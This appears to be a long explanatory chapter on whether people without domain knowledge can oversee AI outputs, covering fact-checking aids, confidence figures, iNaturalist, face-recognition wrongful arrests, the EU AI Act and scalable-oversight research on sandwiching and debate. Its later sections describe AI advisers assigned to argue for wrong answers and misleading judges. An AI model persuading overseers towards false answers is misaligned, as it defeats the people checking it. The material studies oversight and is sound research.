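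When people are shown selected paragraphs from a document, they don't need to know where to look in it. They still have to compare the paragraphs with the answer, and may miss something if the crucial sentence is elsewhere. This matters more for questions about an article's main finding than for questions about a study's location. Irons and colleagues think the whole document may be a better aid for checking complex answers.

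Warren and colleagues compared explanations and evidence in their fact-checking experiment, where 208 non-experts each assessed eight claims. Participants saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open two documents that the verdict was based on. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, while others read an explanation of what made it more or less certain.

Participants found the documents the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was. Those who had explanations consulted the documents less, though they turned to them when an explanation seemed weak or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time only if bad explanations are easy to spot, because readers persuaded by an explanation of a wrong verdict have no reason to open the documents. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and rely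 less on the evidence that could have shown them the AI was wrong.

Evidence has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the sources linked in a chatbot's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, a click revealed the documents on the same page. In an early version without a time limit, people often focused on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers then gave participants five minutes per claim and asked them whether to use the AI's prediction, instead of whether the claim was true. These changes made the experiment more useful for studying reliance on AI, but people with more time might use the evidence even more.

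Readers who have the documents open still need a way to tell good sources from bad ones. Participants tried to judge how reliable the sources were even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. Someone who knows the subject can recognise a respected journal or an impossible number, but a novice has fewer clues. This is one reason web searches did little to help the chatbot users who found misleading pages about man-eating animals.

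### Confidence figures

Kim and colleagues report that the Merlin users also had simpler requests, such as seeing how confident the app was in its answer and getting details that would make the answer easier to check. For instance, if the app labelled a match as an alarm call, a beginner would know which reference recording to play.

A confidence figure can help people who don't know which cases are hard decide what to check. For example, a mushroom app might be right 85% of the time overall, showing 98% confidence for half of its identifications and 72% for the other half, with both figures accurate. A novice who sees these figures can take the less certain half to an expert first, but without them would have no reason to doubt one identification more than another.

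But the figures don't make the other half safe to eat. If eating a poisonous mushroom is a loss of 10,000 units and the meal is worth 10, as assumed earlier, a 2% chance of poisoning is an expected loss of 200 units. A novice who reads "98%" as "certain" would be worse off than one who saw no figure and took every mushroom to a pharmacist.

The confidence figures also have to be accurate, and a novice who can't recognise errors can't check this by using the app. Species missing from the training data pose a particular risk. Many classifiers divide their confidence among the species they were trained on, so a photograph of any other species can still get a high figure for one of those. Forestly used a method designed to reveal some of this uncertainty. It runs the classifier repeatedly with different parts switched off at random, and if the answers vary, the user has a reason to be careful.

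Some real apps give less help than Forestly did. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, an Australian news report, describes a study of 12 mushroom identification tools. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and users did not see how doubtful the identifications were.

### Answering before the AI does

A designer can also delay the AI's answer until users have given their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they can accept a recommendation. Earlier experiments, including the one with sick aliens and a timer, suggest that delaying the answer can reduce over-reliance. It can only help people use knowledge they already have, because it doesn't teach them anything about the subject.

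Answering first helps more when the user's own answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a user's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the user is right 70% of the time, they will disagree with the AI on 34 questions in 100, and the AI will be wrong on 7 of those (21%). When they agree, the AI will be wrong only about 5% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check an answer properly, even though the AI is still usually right. If the user is only guessing, the AI is wrong 10% of the time whether they agree or not, so answering first doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

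The order in which people see the evidence and the answer can also matter. *VArify* (Lee, Lam et al., 2026) describes a system for food scientists that shows the evidence behind a chatbot's answer before the answer. The evidence comes from a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. Before building the system, the researchers watched five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students fixated on the answer and trusted the tables too much.

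In one example from the ordinary version, the system was asked why spinach is good for gout. It recognised "gout" and looked it up, but did not recognise "spinach". The only sign was that the table of recognised terms had no row for spinach, so a user could read every row carefully and still miss the error.

Six people with food-science experience then used the new system. They examined evidence before seeing the answer, and some used their own knowledge to notice that the database was incomplete. But Lee and colleagues found that users could not check a fact that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge, and no change to the screen layout could fix this. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether seeing evidence first led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

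### Asking a community

Other people can supply the missing knowledge, as some Merlin users found when they wrote to local birders. iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs and recordings of wildlife, arranges this on a very large scale. Its AI suggests names to observers, who can accept one or enter their own, and other users then add identifications. A record with a date, a place and a photograph or recording of a wild organism becomes "Research Grade" when more than two-thirds of its identifiers agree on a species, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*. Two matching identifications can be enough, and one may be the observer's.

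The observer doesn't need to know anything about the species, but someone has to be able to identify it. Most of the people who identify other users' records are experienced, so their knowledge largely determines which records get confirmed. Many people can name a common butterfly in California, but there may be almost no one who can name an obscure snail in Brazil.

To measure how accurate its confirmed records are, iNaturalist drew a random sample of 1,000 records in January 2024. It asked users who had previously identified the same species or group to check them, and 887 people took part. *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports the results.

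| Records | Correct | Uncertain | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research Grade** | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| **Research Grade and those still awaiting confirmation** | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| **All records, including casual ones** | 87% | 8% | 5% |

That April, iNaturalist reported that a later check of 10,000 records had again found 95% of Research Grade records correct. These are good results for a site open to complete beginners. However, people in the January check could see the earlier identifications, and some may have leaned towards the name already there, which would make the estimate too high. Its sample also consisted mostly of common species, which people post most often. It included only six Research Grade fungi, one of which was misidentified, so the overall figure offers foragers little reassurance.

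Agreement between two people is good evidence only if they judged separately, but a record can get the same label either way. Suppose the AI names 90% of photographs correctly and the observer always posts its suggestion. A second person, who is also right 90% of the time, judges independently, and when both are wrong they choose the same wrong name one time in five. Out of 1,000 records, they will agree on 810 right names and 2 wrong ones. If the second person copies the AI instead, they will agree on all 1,000 names, and 100 will be wrong.

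In the site's forum discussion *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, one user argued that when people copy the AI's suggestions, the algorithm gets several votes, and the site then trains it on the results. The user proposed showing the AI's suggestion separately and not counting it as anyone's identification. Others objected that experts also pick the AI's suggestion, because it is quicker than typing or because they recognise a species but can't spell it. The site marks identifications that people select from the AI's list, but the mark doesn't show whether the person knew the species.

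Clicking "agree" is also ambiguous. A participant in *Should an observation require 3 IDs to reach "research grade"* pointed out that an observer may click it to thank the identifier, or because they already knew the species. Requiring a third identification would help only if the extra person looked at the photograph and had some knowledge of the subject.

*iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that users confirm misidentifications suggested by the AI, which typically offers European or North American species even for photographs from Brazil. Many of these molluscs are also impossible to identify from an ordinary photograph. Some snails need a view of the shell's opening, and most of the slugs in one family need dissection. A careful identifier would leave such a record at a broader group, but a user who wants a species name can click the one the AI suggests.

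The overall accuracy figures suggest that this doesn't usually happen, but they are weak evidence about tropical snails. The community works best where many knowledgeable people look at the records, and a beginner can't easily tell whether a "Research Grade" label came from two specialists or from two people who trusted the same suggestion. Showing how each identifier reached the name would help. Asking identifiers to note the feature that settled it would also help, although that would take time from the experienced people the site depends on.

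## What can an overseer without domain knowledge catch?

iNaturalist can draw on thousands of volunteers to check a name. A passport office or police force has to give that job to its own staff, many of whom could not do the AI's task well themselves.

A novice who accepts every answer from an AI system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the 5% of answers that are wrong. If the overseer accepts everything too, the organisation ends up with the same decisions the AI would have made alone.

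### What a flag is worth

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer flags the ones that look doubtful. An expert flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. A non-expert flags 30% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs flagged** | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| **Right outputs flagged** | about 48 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
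| **Share of flagged outputs that are wrong** | 46% | 7% |
| **Share of unflagged outputs that are wrong** | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Before review, each output has a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 46% for outputs the expert flags, but only to 7% for those the non-expert flags. A specialist who reviewed all 205 outputs the non-expert flagged would find 15 errors, about five more than in 205 outputs picked at random.

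A flag multiplies the odds of an error by the overseer's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. That ratio is 16 for the expert and 1.5 for the non-expert. The odds before the flag are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, so the expert's flag makes them 16 to 19.

When errors are rarer, the same ratio means that a smaller share of flags is correct, even though the overseers are no worse at the job. Suppose a better AI system makes only 5 errors in 1,000. The expert now catches 4 and wrongly flags about 50, so 7% of the expert's flags are correct, no better than the non-expert's were before. Fewer than 1% of the non-expert's flags are now correct.

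In practice, overseers would probably get worse at catching errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared pairs of faces. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs showed two different people, and nearly 50% when only a tenth did.

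A weak overseer may still be worth having if errors are very harmful. If an organisation discards every output the non-expert flags, it prevents 15 errors, misses the other 35 and loses 190 good outputs. This is worthwhile if an error does more than about 13 times as much harm as losing a good output, which may well be true when the decision is whether to arrest someone.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

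Face recognition is a useful test of human oversight because the check looks easy. The software flags two photographs as a possible match, and a staff member compares them and agrees or disagrees.

People can easily tell whether two photographs show the same person if they know the face. With strangers, average accuracy on standard tests is often only 70% to 80%, according to Mueller and colleagues, and it falls further if the photographs are poor, show different angles or date from different years. This is probably because people have seen a friend's face in many lights and moods, so they know which differences to ignore. They lack this knowledge of a stranger, much as a beginner comparing two warblers doesn't know which markings matter. The most helpful domain knowledge is familiarity with the particular person, which a police officer looking at a suspect on a security video rarely has.

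Familiar faces may also give people too much confidence. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked some volunteers whether they trusted themselves to identify a person, and 73% said yes. That group then got about a quarter of the face pairs wrong.

Searching a database makes the comparison harder still. The software scores the image's similarity to every face on file and returns the highest-scoring faces, known as a candidate list. A larger database contains more lookalikes. If one stranger in 100,000 resembles a suspect closely enough to fool a reviewer, a database of 1,000 faces probably contains no such person, while a database of a million contains about ten. And if the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, a point made in a lawsuit quoted in WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful*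 (2026).

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people review such lists. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. On half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Reviewers had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

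| Reviewers | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist facial examiners** | 7 | 69.1% |
| **Passport staff who check lists among other duties** | 24 | 48.1% |
| **Untrained students and members of the public** | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud. The ordinary passport staff scored slightly lower, though staff in their role check an average of 60 lists a day. Accuracy did not increase with years in the job for either the ordinary staff or the examiners. Reviewers may learn little from practice if, like the novices using the insect classifier, they seldom find out which of their answers were wrong.

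The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as the others to say that nobody matched. Avoiding wrong choices is the more useful skill for police work, since a wrong choice can send an innocent person to jail. White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from other specialists or natural talent explained the difference, and they tested only seven examiners. Individual scores among passport officers and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%.

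Comparing a photograph with a living person is also difficult. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody other than the person in front of them. Some officers were very accurate, but length of service again did not predict which ones.

### How the software's verdict sways the reviewer

Reviewers usually know the software's conclusion before they look. To measure how this affects judgment, Howard and colleagues analysed answers from 343 volunteers about 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, reading "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of this second group saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels contained no real information.

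| Label | Called the pair a match when it was one | Called the pair a match when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70% | 19% |
| **"Same person"** | 72% | 25% |
| **"Different people"** | 66% | 17% |

The "same person" label made volunteers more willing to call any pair a match, whether or not it was one, but did not measurably change their ability to tell faces apart. In terms of signal detection theory, which measures these separately, the label lowered the amount of resemblance people required before saying "same". This suggests that reviewers who already have an answer still look at the faces, and do so just as well as they would without it.

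The label had the same effect whether volunteers were told it came from a computer or a person, although they were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications. The effect was fairly small, adding 6 percentage points to false matches compared with no label. It may be larger when the images are worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that reviewers relied on the algorithm more when the people pictured wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also relied on the software more when they were rushed. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the software's labels even after being told to ignore them.

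Reviewers can also do harm by overruling software that is right. Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces and the verdicts of a real face recognition system. The researchers said the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, and it was right about every pair in this one. Participants did better with its help, but they overruled it often enough that nobody got every pair right. They would have done best to copy its verdicts. If their job had been to oversee the system, every error they reported would have been a false alarm.

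Mueller and colleagues describe five other experiments, by Carragher and Hancock, in which the software did make mistakes. Reviewers let some of these through and reversed many of the software's correct decisions. The average reviewer working with the software did far worse than the software alone. An organisation that adds a human check to a very accurate system may therefore make its decisions less accurate, unless the reviewers are unusually good or have evidence that the software lacks.

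### Wrongful arrests

Police officers usually can get such evidence. Several people have gone to jail because officers did not look for it, or ignored it.

In August 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detective ran an image from the bank's cameras through face recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Both men were Black and had facial hair, but their heads, features and complexions differed. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025 and held him for 15 days. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because he had been at work in Nebraska at the time.

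In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective had no automatic immunity at this stage. No court has yet tested the evidence, so the account of what the detective did is still Osorio's.

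The detective's department already had a policy that face recognition provides leads and cannot justify an arrest without further investigation. The Kentucky League of Cities' (2025) model policy for the state's police contains much the same rule. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Angela Lipps spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. According to her lawsuit, policies there also barred officers from relying on a match alone.

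Catching these mistakes did not take any skill at comparing faces. Jalil Richardson lived 400 miles from the car park in Jacksonville, Florida, where someone had sold a stolen car, and his time cards showed that he was at work. An officer who knew nothing about similarity scores could have phoned his employer to check. Richardson spent 86 days in custody, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

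Police found evidence against the match in Robert Dillon's case. A man had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, 300 miles from Dillon's home, and a search of licence plate readers found no sign of Dillon's cars in the area. The complaint in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) alleges that the officer left this evidence out of the application for an arrest warrant, along with Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the image. The judge who reviews a warrant application is also an overseer, but can weigh only the evidence in it.

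The police report gave the match with Dillon a score of 93%. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the software produced that score from an officer's mobile phone pictures of a screen, in which the suspect's face was partly in shadow. A similarity score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, and an innocent lookalike can also score highly.

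Police also showed photo line-ups to witnesses in both the Dillon and Richardson cases. These line-ups provide little independent confirmation because the software selects people who resemble the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, argues that police then choose the other faces for their resemblance to the *candidate*. The candidate may therefore be the person in the line-up most like the culprit, even if innocent. A witness who picks that face has mostly repeated the software's comparison, much as a birder does by playing only the recording of the species an app suggested. A time card or a licence plate record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

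Police officers sometimes have good evidence that a facial recognition match is wrong and explain it away. In 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its software had matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The arresting officer suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department was part of a conspiracy, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. This is close to a textbook case of automation bias, since he doubted the documents because they contradicted the software's match.

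Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket manager after an impersonator sent his photographs to an undercover officer posing as a child. The facial recognition software correctly identified him, so a perfect examiner of faces would have confirmed the match. Officers needed to ask who controlled the account to discover that he hadn't sent the photographs.

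Reason reports that the ACLU has counted at least 15 Americans whom police have wrongly arrested since 2019 after bad face recognition matches. The count includes only cases that became public, and nobody knows how many bad matches officers checked and dropped, so it can't show how often police catch the software's errors. The cases do suggest that non-experts have the best chance of catching an error when they can check facts the software didn't use, such as whether an employer can confirm that the suspect was at work. Many AI outputs, such as a flagged patch on a mammogram, offer no such facts to check.

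### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that identify people by their faces. Under *Article 14* of the Act, suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Suppliers must also help overseers stay alert to the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. Under *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

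Knowing about a bias may do little to remove it. If people follow labels that researchers have told them to ignore, a warning in a manual is unlikely to protect a busy official. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the focus on suppliers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, a reviewer whose employer allows 18 seconds per case may not have time to check the output, even if the supplier has explained automation bias clearly.

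The duty to appoint competent people is more promising, but job titles and years of service are poor evidence of competence. White and colleagues found that passport staff with an average of eight years' service were no better than students, and suggested choosing reviewers by testing them on the task.

Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a face search, before anyone acts on it. Howard and colleagues' volunteers wrongly confirmed 25% of false matches when the label read "same person". If two reviewers each did the same and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only about 6% of false matches. The real figure would be higher, because people tend to find the same faces confusing. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, separate groups' ratings of the face pairs correlated at around 0.9.

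The requirement for two people also has an exception for police, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not apply where a false match does the most harm. However, Article 26 forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that searches for people in recorded material. This rule resembles the Kentucky ruling and has the same weakness, since an officer could add a line-up to the match and say the decision no longer rested on the software alone.

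As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The duties for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include face recognition, were due to start on 2 August 2026 (FPF, 2026), but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by these dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

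### Does a human check make a flawed system acceptable?

Requiring people to oversee an AI system could do harm if they are unable to do so. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the promise of a human check also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

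Some responses to the wrongful arrests fit this prediction. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the software that produced Dillon's name, said the software's results are never "matches" and called the arrest "a people problem". Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail in Missouri after a search on a blurry image of a masked man. He says police used Amazon's software. Amazon replied that its terms forbid police to use its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*.

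The sheriff's office has a point, since an officer who ignores a licence plate search has made his own mistake. But if many officers in different departments make the same mistake despite written policies, anyone deciding whether to supply or buy the software should expect it. Blaming each officer does not change how the next one will respond to a match.

Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the system. Green calls this institutional oversight. It moves the main check from an employee who has seconds to judge one output to a body that has time to examine the system's record, so it also suits people who cannot judge single outputs.

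One reply to Green is that oversight fails mainly when organisations neglect what it needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out those needs in a framework that treats monitoring as signal detection, as the example of the 1,000 outputs does. Signs of trouble have to be visible in time, and the overseer has to be able to notice them and distinguish them from harmless signals. The overseer also needs the opportunity, skill and resources to stop or change what the system does. By this standard, most of the people in the wrongful-arrest cases did not have what they needed for oversight. The officer in Reno had no departmental policy to follow, and when he rang his supervisor about the conflicting documents, the supervisor told him to make the arrest.

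White and colleagues' examiners are some of the best evidence for this reply, since they did about 20 percentage points better than ordinary staff on the same lists. But they still got three lists in ten wrong, which shows the reply's limits. More time would probably have helped. Howard and colleagues note that forensic examiners can spend weeks or months on a single comparison. A passport office with thousands of applications could not spend that long on each one. Where good oversight takes more resources than the AI saves, we return to Green's question of whether to use the system at all.

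Both sides need to know how many errors the overseers in a particular workplace catch. White and colleagues suggest measuring this by slipping known matches into the lists that staff review. An employer could similarly plant 20 wrong outputs among the ordinary ones. An overseer like the non-expert in the example would catch about 6 and one like the expert about 16, a difference large enough to detect in a test this small. The employer would have to spread the planted errors over several weeks, because people catch more errors when errors are common, and planting all 20 in one afternoon would overstate how many the staff normally catch.

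## Can debate, critique or a second AI supply the missing knowledge?

An employer can plant wrong outputs among the ordinary ones only if somebody knows which outputs are wrong. Identifying them gets harder as AI systems take on work that few people could do as well. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem also affects training, because language models learn partly from people's ratings, and raters who can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both.

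Time and a search engine do little to make up for missing knowledge. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the whole web. People with or studying for doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the others about 12%.

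When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest subset, well short of the specialists, but AI models have since passed them. Walker (2026), in *GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A)*, lists a score of 85.2% on the subset for one model released in November 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with the specialists' 65%, because the subset contains only questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also concludes that AI has broadly overtaken experts on well-defined tasks that are easy to score. A non-specialist who checks an AI's answer to a question like these is now checking a system that outperforms the specialist they might have asked.

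### Sandwiching

To test whether some form of help lets non-experts judge such answers, researchers need to know the right answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task, such as giving medical advice, at which an AI system is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality results from the system without the experts' help, and the experts then score the results. A method that works in this setting might keep working when no expert is better than the AI.

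One reader replied to Cotra that the problem is centuries old, giving the example of a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The reader thought that an owner who knew the law would usually get a much better contract, and that nobody had found a good way to close this gap in knowledge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies a similar case, in which users without software expertise guide a model and an expert judges how well the final document matches what the users wanted.

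Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chatbot and two sets of four-option questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers used published answers instead of the experts.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 57.2% | 48.6% |
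| **Chatbot alone, best method** | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| **People with the chatbot** | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| **Experts (published estimates)** | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and some checked whether its answers were consistent by asking about each option in a new conversation. But they sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them. Unlike real overseers, participants saw the right answer after every question. Each group also had only four people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each for doing too well without help.

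The gain on the exam questions may not have required any skill at catching the chatbot's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer these questions correctly. They suggest that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the chatbot.

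The numbers are consistent with this. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. The chatbot was also right 57% of the time when asked directly, without the techniques behind its best score. If the person takes its answer to every question they can't answer, and it is right on 57% of those too, their score rises to about 76% without their having caught a single mistake. This strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

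Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with people who lacked knowledge of the subjects. Participants knew the AI was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, with 192 people, GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Some participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it, which improved their accuracy when it was wrong but not overall. In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also had its guidance on how to do so. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

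### How a debate works

Reading arguments for both answers resembles debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The opposing AI has a reason to point out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the judge doesn't have to find it. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debate went as follows:

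1. The researchers gave two copies of a model the same question and assigned one the right answer and the other a wrong one.
2. Both wrote an argument of up to 150 words, without seeing what the other was writing.
3. They read each other's arguments and wrote again, for three rounds in all.
4. Software compared any quotations with the story and marked the ones that matched. The judge was to trust only those.
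5. The judge read the whole exchange and chose an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, a setup researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Question only** | 60% | 48% |
| **Single adviser** | 78% | 54% |
| **Debate** | 88% | 76% |

The human judges came close to the 89% accuracy that other researchers had recorded for people who could read the stories. Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept the best 21, so the judges were not typical members of the public. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by picking poor quotations.

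In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. When a single AI advised the judge instead, making the adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer debate if AI systems are going to become more persuasive anyway.

### Why hidden text made debate look good

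Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task. Judges also generally did better with debate than with no help when the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see. On text questions without a hidden article, one judge model did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037) and another showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). The weakest judge did better alone, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

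When debaters argue about a text the judge can't see, they can quote evidence that the judge can understand without expertise. If one debater argues that a character left the ship because he was ill, and the other quotes a verified line in which the doctor declares him fit, the judge can see the problem. But if two debaters disagree about which of two chemical reactions is faster, each can give a fluent explanation, and a judge who knows no chemistry can't tell which is true. Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a different story. Passages from source documents had a similar advantage over written explanations among the aids for non-experts.

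Even then, debate was a poor substitute for reading the article. Kenton and colleagues' judges were most accurate when they read it and answered the question themselves.

Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI that argued for the answer it preferred, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot. On text questions without an article, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who heard only this AI tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent led judges to reject wrong answers much more often, but also to reject more right ones, and their overall accuracy was no better.

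### Debates about real claims, with human judges

Later experiments showed debates to people who already had opinions on the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The AIs had reference sources and cited them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and gave the debaters no hidden text. They collected 507 judgements across five versions of the experiment. The table shows how often people were right before and after hearing from the AI.

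| Claims and judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19, mainstream views** | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| **COVID-19, sceptical views** | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| **Unfamiliar science and technology** | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views most, with a 15.2-point advantage over the single adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. But debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points. The advantage was larger for people with mainstream views because the single adviser misled them, often by talking them out of right answers.

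Carro and colleagues' result is encouraging because their judges had no verified quotations to rely on, but it is less secure than the 16-point rise makes it seem. A group that starts at 41% on a two-option question is scoring below chance, and would probably move back towards 50% if some members guessed again. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 people per group.

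Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Comparisons with a single adviser overstate the benefit of debate, because real chatbots are usually right more than half the time. Before seeing any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly. Someone who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates between copies of a stronger model. Researchers would need to show that debate helps on questions where nobody can assume the AI's first answer is accurate, but judges are hardest to score on those questions.

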